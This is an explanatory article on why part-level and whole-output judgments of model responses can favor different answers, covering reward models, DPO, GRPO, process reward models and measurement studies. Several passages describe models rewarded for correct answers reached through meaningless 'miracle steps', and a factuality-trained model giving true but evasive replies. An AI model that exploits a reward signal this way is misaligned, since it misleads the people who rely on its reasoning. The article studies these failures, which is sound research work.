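# When part-level and whole-output judgments disagree about which response is better

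## What does it mean for the parts and the whole to disagree?

Developers improve models that generate text, images or video largely by judging their output and training them toward output that scores well. The judge may be a person, another model or a short program. A *whole-output judgment* is a single score, verdict or preference for a complete response. A *part-level judgment* covers one piece of a response, such as a reasoning step, a factual claim, a region of an image, a segment of a video or a token (the word or word fragment a language model produces at each step).

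A judgment of a response's parts can conflict with a judgment of the whole, even though the whole consists of those parts. For example, people may prefer an answer that contains an error to one that contains none, and a program that checks only the last line of a solution will pass one whose reasoning makes no sense if that line is correct. When the two judgments conflict, training a model on either one pushes it away from the responses that the other favors.

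### Judging the whole

The simplest whole-output judgment is a human preference. HH-RLHF, a dataset described in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024), contains 170,000 chats in which an AI assistant gives two different replies and an annotator marks the better one. Two responses to the same prompt, one labeled preferred and the other rejected, are called a *preference pair*.

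Some studies also ask how strong the preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how language models use memory, participants saw a query with two responses side by side and rated their overall preference on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The instructions did not tell them to favor the more personalized response. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. A single human preference is therefore a noisy measurement, and some apparent conflicts between the parts and the whole will arise because an annotator would have chosen differently on another day.

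Human judgments are also slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a complete response and outputs a number. For two summaries of the same news story, it might output 1.3 and 0.4.

When a question has a known answer, a program can judge the response. An *answer checker* compares the last line of a math solution with the reference answer, or runs a piece of code against tests, and returns pass or fail. In one problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14. A solution that ends in 14 gets a 1 and any other solution gets a 0, regardless of the steps before the last line.

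The checker's score is an *outcome reward*, a reward that depends only on the final result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more loosely, calling any model that scores a complete response an "outcome reward model", even one trained on human preferences. The difference matters here because a person comparing two essays reads their sentences before judging them, while an answer checker evaluates only the final answer.

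### Judging the parts

For reasoning, the usual part is the step. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, had human labelers go through model-written math solutions line by line and mark each step positive, negative or neutral. Positive meant correct and reasonable. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a step that was technically valid but a poor suggestion. In the fraction problem, the line 5x = 6x − 14 deserves a positive label, and a line reading 5x = 6x − 7 would deserve a negative one. The labelers produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A model that learns from such labels to score each step is a *process reward model* (PRM), and its scores are *process rewards*. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, with a problem *p* and a solution τ made of steps τ₁ to τₙ, the two kinds of model compute

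$$r = R(p, \tau) \quad \text{(outcome)} \qquad\qquad r_i = R(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i) \quad \text{(process)}$$

The outcome model returns one number for the whole solution, while the process model returns one for each step, given the problem and the steps before it.

PRMs differ in what their step scores measure. Liu and colleagues explain that some PRMs predict whether a step is correct, while others predict how much it contributes to reaching the right answer. A true but pointless remark scores well on correctness and poorly on contribution. A step's score may not be a judgment of that step at all. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one reward model to make a prediction after every step, but they labeled every step by whether the final answer was correct.

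The parts can also be as small as single tokens. Liu and colleagues mention a method that assigns a value to each token, so that a search program can choose among continuations as the model writes. For example, after "5x = 6x −", the token "14" should get a high value and "7" a low one.

In images, the part is usually a region. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, describe an earlier dataset that marks where the visual defects are in a generated picture, which might mean outlining a hand with six fingers. For video, they cut two clips into short segments, for example of one second, and collected a preference for each. Comparing segments only makes sense if the same second shows roughly the same thing in both clips, so they made the clips by adding different noise to copies of one real video and having the model clean up each copy, which preserved the motion and changed the details.

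In a long factual answer, each part is a claim. Tools such as VeriScore use a language model to break a response into claims, search the web for evidence on each, and decide whether the evidence supports it. The share of supported claims is the response's *factual precision*.

Comparing two responses by their parts also requires an *aggregation rule*, a formula that combines the part scores into one score. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, while others use a sum, a mean or a minimum.

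Part-level labels hold information that a whole-output preference discards. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues this for rubrics, which are weighted checklists of criteria. If we know which criteria each response meets, we can work out which response scores higher, but we can't work out which criteria a response met just from knowing that it won. Working out the preference this way assumes that it comes from the rubric. A person giving an overall preference may disagree with the rubric, and then even detailed part-level labels won't show which response that person preferred.

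### How judgments become training

The step from human preferences to a reward model usually goes through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise comparisons that also serves to rate sports teams. It gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*, and sets the probability that people prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

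The probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The two summaries with scores of 1.3 and 0.4 have a gap of 0.9, which gives the higher-scoring one a 71% chance of being preferred. Developers train a reward model on preference pairs by minimizing −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*w) − *r*(*x*, *y*l)), where *y*w is the preferred response and *y*l the rejected one. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Each pair records only which response was preferred.

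*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly. It gives each response an implied reward, and the DPO loss for one pair depends on the gap between the two implied rewards:

$$\hat{r}(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_w) - \hat{r}(y_l)\big)$$

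Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a reference copy, typically the model before training, and each π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model would write response *y* to prompt *x*. The difference between the two logarithms measures how much more likely a response is under the model in training than under the reference. This difference times β replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, where β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. So the loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

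The size of each update depends on how wrong the model is about the pair. If its implied rewards favor the rejected response by 0.9, the update has a weight of 0.71. If they favor the preferred response by 0.9, the weight is 0.29. The same weight applies to every token in a response. Because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, training on the label "preferred" pushes up the probability of every sentence in it, including any false one.

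In *reinforcement learning* the model writes its own responses during training, a reward scores them, and updates make the high-scoring ones more likely. A high score means little without something to compare it with, since an easy question earns high scores for everyone. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same question. The model samples a group of *G* responses, each gets a reward *r*ᵢ, and response *i* has the *advantage*

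$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a reward model, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the version with an answer checker, where each reward is 1 or 0. Suppose the model samples four solutions and one is correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are correct, every numerator is zero and the question contributes nothing.

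The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of producing larger advantages on questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question. If only one of the 64 were correct, its advantage would be about 7.9, but if half were correct, each correct response would have an advantage of 1. Some later work subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

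With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so a nonsensical step in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the sound steps around it. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version, in which a PRM scores every step, the algorithm normalizes the scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones.

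### Reversals, mixed pairs and lucky answers

Suppose someone asks a model a factual question and gets two responses. Response A answers the question, but one of its five sentences is false. Response B has five true sentences but does not answer the question. The part-level judgments favor B, since 100% of its sentences are true, compared with 80% of A's. The person who asked prefers A. This is a *reversal*, a pair in which the combined part-level judgments favor one response and the whole-output judgment favors the other.

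A real model has given an answer similar to Response B. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe training a model at Meta to make fewer factual errors. In an early experiment, they asked it "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high factual precision, but the person asking would have learned only that Wildes is an immigration attorney.

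A *mixed pair* is a pair in which each response is better in some parts, whichever wins overall. Wu and colleagues give the example of two videos where the first is better in frames 1 and 2 and the second is better in frame 3. In over 60% of the pairs in their data, each response was better in some segments. A mixed pair need not be a reversal. If the annotator prefers the first video overall, that preference matches a majority count of the frames and conflicts only with frame 3, where the winner is worse. If the annotator prefers the second video, perhaps because frame 3 of the first has a grotesque defect, the pair is both mixed and a reversal.

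A reversal does not have to be mixed, either. Judged on truth alone, no sentence in A is better than any sentence in B, yet A wins the overall comparison.

Both of these are easy to confuse with a conflict inside a single response, such as a *spurious success*, where flawed parts lead to a correct final result. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a word problem about how many face masks a man called Tyrion uses every two days, if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. A model trained only on whether its final answers were correct multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day, wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", and then multiplied by 2 to reach 12. The answer is right, but the middle of the reasoning is meaningless. An answer checker gives such a solution full marks, and Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their own automatic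 grading misgraded solutions of this sort.

The mismatch can also go the other way. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, describe a model that was asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The model established that Norman Jewison, who directed *Moonstruck*, was born in 1926 and that Nicole Holofcener, who directed *Please Give*, was born in 1960. It concluded that Jewison was born first, but then answered *Please Give*. They call the reasoning in this response *locally sound* because the evidence and the earlier steps support every substantive step. The response is still not *globally sufficient*, which would require its reasoning to pursue the question asked and establish the answer given.

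A reversal is a disagreement about how to rank two responses, so neither the Tyrion solution nor the film answer is a reversal by itself, though each could be one of the two responses in a reversal. For example, suppose one solution reaches the right answer through faulty steps, and another is sound until an error in its last line makes its answer wrong. Checking only the final answer ranks the first solution higher, while comparing the share of sound steps ranks the second higher.

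A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another, or make it worse. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2025) handles mixed pairs by ignoring false sentences in the preferred response and true sentences in the rejected one during training. But it chooses the preferred response by its share of true sentences, so its training data cannot contain a reversal. Given responses A and B, it would label B as preferred, encourage all five of its sentences, and teach the model to write true things that do not answer the question. A process reward model could catch the sentence about Tyrion's masks, but if it scores only correctness, it would also give B full marks. An answer checker would rank A above B, provided the false sentence is not the answer itself, but it would also accept the Tyrion solution.

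## How often do they disagree?

Most published measurements count conflicts inside a single response, where every step is sound but the response fails, or a step is flawed but the response succeeds. They do not count reversals, whose frequency depends on which responses are compared. For example, two solutions that reach the right answer through equally flawed steps tie on both judgments. The rates below are therefore not comparable with the finding that over 60% of one set of video pairs were mixed.

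### Sound steps in answers that fail

The most detailed count comes from the September 2026 study by Chu and colleagues, the source of the film answer about *Please Give* and *Moonstruck*. They drew 1,300 questions from three multi-hop benchmarks, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Each question came with the necessary passages and some irrelevant ones. Human screeners removed any question whose passages did not support exactly one answer, or whose reference answer was wrong, because a model could fail these without reasoning badly. Three open models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B) answered the remaining 866 questions in numbered steps, which gave 2,598 responses.

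Two annotators labeled each response. They disagreed on about a third of the responses, and another person settled those disagreements. The annotators judged the steps before seeing the model's answer, and judged whether the steps led to that answer before seeing the correct one. This order kept a correct answer from making weak steps look better.

In symbols, the local soundness of a response *y* is a product over its substantive steps:

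$$L(y) = \prod_t \ell_t$$

Here ℓₜ is 1 for a sound step and 0 for an unsound one, so a single unsound step makes *L* zero. Global sufficiency is *G* = *A* × *C*, where *alignment* (*A*) is 1 if the steps address the question asked and *closure* (*C*) is 1 if the steps would establish the answer given, assuming they are true. For the film response, *L* and *A* are both 1 but *C* is 0.

| | Holds together as a whole | Fails as a whole |
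|---|---|---|
| Every step sound | 1,914 | 145 |
| At least one unsound step | 371 | 168 |

The two judgments disagreed on 516 responses, or 19.9%. Of these, 145 had sound steps but failed as a whole. They make up 46.3% of all responses that failed as a whole. Like the film response, 69 of the 145 established the correct answer and then gave a different one. Another 51 pursued something other than what the question asked, and 25 stopped before establishing the answer.

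Some of the 371 responses that held together despite an unsound step reached wrong answers. Closure is judged as if the steps were true, so a response can start from an invented fact, reason consistently to a wrong answer, and still hold together. In the whole study, 199 responses held together and were wrong, so at least 172 of the 371 were correct. When correct responses that had an unsound step and also failed as a whole are added, the published counts imply that at least 187 of the 2,114 correct answers, or 8.8%, contained an unsound step.

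Chu and colleagues also tested three tools that check a response's claims against evidence: RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore. They set each tool's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 5% of the 1,914 reliable responses. At best, the tools flagged 11.0% of the 145 responses that failed even though every step was sound, compared with 40.8% of the responses with an unsound step.

This is because these tools measure whether the evidence supports a response's claims. If a model answers the wrong question using true facts, they may flag nothing. Even when the final answer is false, it is only one claim among several. RAGAS, for instance, measures factual precision, the share of claims that are supported. If it split the film response into five steps and a false answer, the score would be 5/6, or 83%. The 145 responses also averaged 83% on RAGAS, not far below the 92% average for reliable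 responses. Responses with an unsound step averaged 63%.

Two other automated judges did better without receiving the evidence. One checked alignment and caught 66.7% of the responses that pursued the wrong target. The other checked closure and caught 56.5% of the responses that established the correct answer but gave a different one. Each judge still missed more than half of the 145 responses.

### Can training close the gap?

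Chu and colleagues then developed a training method, E-Closure, that targets the links between evidence, question, steps and answer. Each training example has an original version and two edited ones. In one example, the passages say that Ada wrote a book and came from Paris, France, and the correct answer is "France". The first edit changes Ada's birthplace to Berlin, Germany, which changes the steps and the answer. The second edit keeps the passages but changes what the question asks for.

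The model learns to write the right response to each version. An additional loss compares the output *z* that fits an input *u* with the output *z*′ that fits the other version:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|z|}\log \pi_\theta(z \mid u) - \frac{1}{|z'|}\log \pi_\theta(z' \mid u)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens keeps length from determining the comparison. The loss pushes Δ above 0.5 in both directions for three links: changing the evidence must change the first step that depends on it, changing the question must change the steps, and changing the steps must change the answer. For example, "Germany" must become more likely than "France" after steps that lead to Germany, and less likely than "France" after steps that lead to France.

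GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judged the trained models' responses. Averaged over the three benchmarks and three models, 5.4% of responses before training had sound steps but failed as a whole. Ordinary fine-tuning on good responses increased both accuracy and this rate, which rose to between 10.4% and 10.7%. Training on preferences between complete responses brought the rate to 11.6%. E-Closure had the highest accuracy, 92.8%, and the lowest rate of any trained version, 6.2%, though this was still higher than the untrained models' rate.

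Part of the increase comes from how responses are classified. A response counts toward this rate only if all its steps are sound, so repairing the steps of a failing response adds it to the count. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three benchmarks, E-Closure raised the share of Qwen3-8B's responses with only sound steps from 43.1% to 84.2%. The share of responses that failed as a whole fell slightly, from 28.2% to 27.1%, but the share that failed despite having only sound steps rose from 11.0% to 18.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, raised the overall failure rate on MuSiQue to 37.5%.

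### Flawed steps behind correct math answers

In mathematics, researchers have mostly measured the opposite conflict, in which a correct answer follows a flawed step. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions from open Qwen and Llama models and asked people with doctoral-level mathematical training to find the first error in each. Errors included wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications that affected the solution's validity. Up to five annotators checked each solution, and the team discarded the roughly 30% on which no three agreed, so the rates describe only cases that experts could agree on.

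| Problems | Correct-answer solutions | With a flawed step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (high school competitions) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Two other human checks also found that flawed reasoning in correct-answer solutions became more common as problems got harder. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the same four benchmarks. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a 72-billion-parameter model, though its annotators could overlook minor errors that did not affect the answer. The second paper also found that model size was a poor guide to the rate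 of flawed reasoning. On problems from AIME, a US competition, a math model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than the general-purpose Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

A simple model from Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, helps explain the effect of difficulty. Suppose a model reasons validly on a share α of its attempts and then always gets the right answer, while a flawed attempt gets the right answer with probability ε. The model is correct on a share α + ε(1 − α) of attempts. The flawed share of its correct answers is then

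$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\alpha + \varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

With ε at 0.1, a model that reasons validly 80% of the time has flawed reasoning behind 2.4% of its correct answers. If harder problems cut valid reasoning to 20%, the figure rises to 28.6%. It rises because valid attempts are rarer, while flawed attempts still succeed at the same rate. In practice ε will also vary with the problem, so the formula explains the direction of the trend better than its size.

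In ProcessBench, the reverse conflict, sound steps and a wrong answer, made up less than 1% of cases, and the team discarded them. In Chu and colleagues' study of multi-hop questions, 132 of the 484 wrong answers had only sound steps. Much of this difference probably comes from how each study separates the steps from the answer. A math solution usually states its answer in the last step, so an annotator can mark that step as the error. Chu and colleagues kept the answer separate from the steps, so the step judgments didn't cover a switch like the one in the film response.

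### Grading the answer or the whole solution

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, graded the same solutions both ways. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards for correct final answers only, and gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024. One score counted a problem as solved if any attempt had the right answer. The other also required Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the reasoning sound. The model solved 26.7% of the problems under the stricter score, 31.2 percentage points fewer than under the looser one. Allowing so many attempts inflates the looser score, because each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

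The flaws behind such answers vary in seriousness. Human annotators sorted the model's solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning into six types. The most common flaw was ignoring a condition, such as dividing by *x* without first ruling out *x* = 0. Other solutions contained a "miracle step", where the derivation breaks down but the model gives the right answer anyway. In one example, the model solves a wrong equation, gets *x* = −827, and then writes the correct answer, *x* = 73, on the next line.

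A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish the missing condition from the miracle step. Graders of full proofs can use finer categories. In *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), evaluators graded model solutions to problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and recorded any final answer separately. A solution with some essential steps but a serious gap could be partially correct, while one with no useful, non-trivial information was incorrect.

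Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5-thinking's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4's in 11 of 26 and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. The team chose questions that tend to produce this failure, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower. Newer models have since replaced all four, and these results do not cover them.

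### Why published rates conflict

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of mismatch between answer and reasoning is "extremely low" on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, for every model tested. Mismatches were far more common when models had to pick the better of two responses and explain the choice. Ye and colleagues found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of math responses with correct answers, which they use to motivate PROF, a method for filtering training data. The two studies differ in almost every way that could affect the rate.

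| Measurement | Problems | Model | Judge | Flawed share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | MATH-500 | Several | Gemini 2.5 Pro | "Extremely low" |
| Ye and colleagues, before reinforcement learning | Not stated | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Claude | 26.28% |
| Ye and colleagues, after reinforcement learning | Test problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with GRPO | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% |
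| Zheng and colleagues | MATH | Open models from 2024 or earlier | Human experts | 18.8% |

Harder problems could account for some of the gap. Ye and colleagues trained on a collection that runs from school exercises to international olympiads, and if their 2,000 samples came from there, many of the problems would be harder than those in MATH-500. But the 18.8% in ProcessBench is also for MATH problems, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation.

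The rate also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 42.0% of MATH-500 correctly before reinforcement learning and 81.6% after training with GRPO. A model that seldom reasons validly should reach more of its correct answers through flawed reasoning, and the audit after training found a lower rate of flawed reasoning among correct answers, 8%. Training may not explain the whole drop, since the two audits may have used different problems and different versions of Claude.

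The judges' tasks also differed. In their published audit instructions, Ye and colleagues tell the judge to mark a response as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported, and they list skipped steps and guessing as flaws. For MATH-500, Gemini compared each solution with a reference solution. A response that follows the reference but skips two lines of algebra could pass that comparison and fail the audit. Gemini seems able to find flaws when told what to look for, since it agreed closely with human experts when Mang and colleagues gave it their six types of flaw. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's audit is only approximate, particularly on how much detail a solution needs.

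Studies that use weak judges can undercount these disagreements because the judges miss flawed steps. Zhang and colleagues tested process reward models on the ProcessBench solutions that had correct answers but flawed steps. Their best model located the error in 58.1% of these solutions, averaged across the four benchmarks, and the best model from another team located it in 27.8%.

The MATH-500 paper explains its low rate by the number of possible answers, which makes a correct guess unlikely. This is reasonable for blind guessing, but a model may have other ways to get the answer. When Mang and colleagues made their small model answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They think the model had probably memorized some answers before training on the task. Many flawed solutions also reach the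 correct answer without luck, because a skipped step or an unchecked condition often leaves the answer unchanged.

Both results can therefore be right. Mismatches may be rare when capable models solve MATH-500 problems and the judge compares their work with a reference, but common when a judge strictly audits a weaker model's work. Neither figure is a general rate for mathematical reasoning, and we can't tell from the published results how much of the gap comes from the problems, the models or the judges. To separate these causes, researchers would need to give both judges the same responses under both sets of instructions.

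## Why can they disagree when neither is mistaken?

Part-level and whole-output judgments can favor different responses even when all of them are accurate. The conflict can come from how the part scores are combined, from flaws that no single part contains, or from different ideas of what makes a part good. Mistakes also cause disagreements, and these look much the same to an observer.

### The same scores can pick different winners

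Suppose a process reward model scores the four steps of one solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and gives all four steps of another solution 0.7. The aggregation rule determines which solution scores higher overall.

| Rule | Uneven solution (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2) | Steady solution (0.7 four times) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.9 | 2.8 | Uneven |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.70 | Uneven |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.7 | Uneven |
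| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.7 | Steady |
| Product | 0.146 | 0.240 | Steady |
| Geometric mean | 0.618 | 0.70 | Steady |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct, the sum is the expected number of correct steps, which is slightly higher for the uneven solution. The product is the probability that the solution contains no errors, provided the errors are independent, and it is higher for the steady solution. A teacher giving partial credit might care about the number of correct steps, while someone who needs a valid proof cares whether there is any error.

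A plain sum also favors longer solutions. Four steps at 0.9 add up to 3.6, but eight mediocre steps at 0.5 add up to 4.0, and restating the problem can raise any solution's total. The product favors shorter solutions. Four steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.81 and twelve multiply to 0.54, although no step in the longer solution is worse. The geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores, removes this effect and gives both solutions 0.95.

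*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how much the choice of rule matters. For each question, a process reward model from the Qwen family scored the steps of 32 solutions, and each rule picked the solution with the highest combined score. The product and the geometric mean picked different solutions on 121 of 500 GSM8K questions and 216 of 500 MATH-500 questions, but accuracy hardly changed. Both rules picked a correct answer on 447 of the GSM8K questions, and on MATH-500 the product was right on 372 and the geometric mean on 369. In most of the disagreements both solutions had the right answer, so the choice of rule mainly affected which reasoning was selected.

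Zheng also deleted one step from a solution, put the edited copy among the candidates, and scored it again. Because step scores are below 1, removing a step raises the product unless the scores of the remaining steps fall. Across seven scoring models and two benchmarks, the edit changed which candidate scored highest more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. For the Qwen model, the gap was only one or two points, which could be chance.

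Developers often choose a rule for combining scores based on how serious a failure would be. *AdaRubric* (2026), a method for grading AI agents on multi-step tasks, uses a weighted mean by default but recommends the minimum for safety-critical tasks, where any failed step is disqualifying. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared four rules for selecting math solutions and found that the mean performed slightly better than the others, but adopted the minimum on the grounds that a single error invalidates a proof.

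### Some flaws belong to no single part

An aggregation rule can only combine the scores it receives. If a clinical note leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy, every sentence in it can still be true, and no formula for combining the sentences' scores will reveal the omission.

A judge who reads the whole note could notice what is missing, but language models are bad at this. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes in which one note had a single error and its twin did not. They tested eight designs for an LLM judge that reads the consultation transcript and scores the note. When the error was added or altered content, the judges scored the flawed note below its twin in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design. When the error was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.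 Doctors may not share this weakness. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as they caught objective errors.

The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. An omission then becomes a failed check on a particular fact, so a part-level judgment can find it, but the parts now come from what the response should contain. The more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones.

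A reader who sees only one part of a response can't detect that it contradicts another part. In a short story, "Anna was an only child" and "Anna phoned her brother" are each fine alone, but they contradict each other.

Order can mislead in a similar way. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent toward Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. A summary that reports the outing first suggests that it provoked the violence, which shifts the blame to Amy even though every event in the summary happened.

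They made 1,303 sets of such summaries by splitting accurate summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffling the events, and having a language model write them up in the new order. FactScore, a tool that checks a text claim by claim, had a 50.45% chance of scoring an accurate summary above a shuffled one, which is close to guessing. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind FactScore, had a 64.23% chance when it judged each summary as a whole, so the whole-output judgment was more accurate here but still unreliable. Its success rate fell as the shuffling became subtler, from 68.77% on the most scrambled summaries to 58.57% on the least. The team's own tool, which checks the order of events as well as individual facts, beat the existing claim-by-claim tools by more than 8 points.

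### Some parts matter more than others

Suppose someone asks how many planets the solar system has. One response says nine and then makes nine true statements about planets. Another correctly says eight, but two of its nine other statements are wrong. If every claim counts equally, the first response scores 90% and the second 80%, even though only the second answers the question correctly. If the number of planets counts ten times as much as any other claim, the scores become 9/19, or 47%, and 17/19, or 89%.

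The planet question comes from Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They took model responses to 6,733 questions and had a language model remove or falsify the most important piece of information in each, changing as little else as possible. On open-ended questions, the original responses had an average FactScore of 83.62%. Removing the key information left it at 83.58%, and falsifying it lowered the score only to 78.84%.

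A model then labeled each claim as vital, okay or less important, and only the vital ones were counted. On questions with a single answer, falsifying the key fact now cut precision from 72.81% to 48.73%. Removing the fact still made almost no difference, because precision covers only the claims a response makes. Catching the removal required a list of the vital facts that a good answer would include. Responses contained 52.44% of those facts before the removal and 27.45% after.

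Two judges can agree on the truth of every claim and still disagree about which response is better because they give the claims different importance weights. In a biography, for example, there is no obvious way to rank the subject's birthplace, career and achievements. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of details in clinical consultations, the models' agreement was 0.177 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, agreement between another pair of models reached 0.662. Some of that improvement may come from the change of models and details, but a shared rubric probably helps, much as fixed severity weights do in translation scoring. Even when judges agree under a rubric, a particular user may care about something else.

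### A "good" step can mean three things

A step score can measure whether the step is correct, how likely the solution is to succeed after it, or whether it was better than the alternatives. The second quantity is the *value* of the partial solution, usually the chance that the model will reach the right answer from there. The third is the step's *advantage*, which applies to a single step the kind of comparison that GRPO makes between whole responses. If *V*(*s*) is the value of a partial solution *s*, the advantage of adding step *a* is

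$$A(s, a) = V(s + a) - V(s)$$

*V*(*s*) averages over all the steps the model might take next, so a positive advantage means this step was better than the model's typical choice. In the invented cases below, the three measures rank the steps differently.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | Yes | 50% | 50% | 0 |
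| Picks a method that works | Yes | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Does valid algebra that leads nowhere | Yes | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| Makes a slip on an easy problem, which the model usually catches | No | 95% | 85% | −10 points |

The slip is the only incorrect step, but it has the highest value because the problem is easy. The valid algebra has the worst advantage.

These meanings also require different aggregation rules. Zhang and colleagues point out that multiplying step scores is reasonable when each score is the probability that a step is correct, but not when each score predicts eventual success. If the chance of success is 80% after each of five steps, the product is 33%, but the solution still has an 80% chance because the last score already reflects the earlier steps. In their experiments, PRMs trained to predict success did best with the last score, while PRMs trained on judgments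 of correctness did better with the product or the minimum.

Zhang and colleagues also labeled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, by asking a language model whether each step was correct and by having a model finish the solution several times from each step. The two methods agreed on where the errors were in only about 40% of the data. Some of the disagreement is noise, but even perfect labels would differ, because a model can still reach the right answer after an incorrect step or fail to reach it after a correct one.

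People, too, may be judging something other than the sum of the parts. Researchers who train agents often show people two short clips of behavior and ask which is better. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning that it falls less far short of the best possible decisions. When every action has a certain result, the two quantities are

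$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t \qquad\qquad \text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at each moment, and *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward that anyone could still collect from situation *s*.

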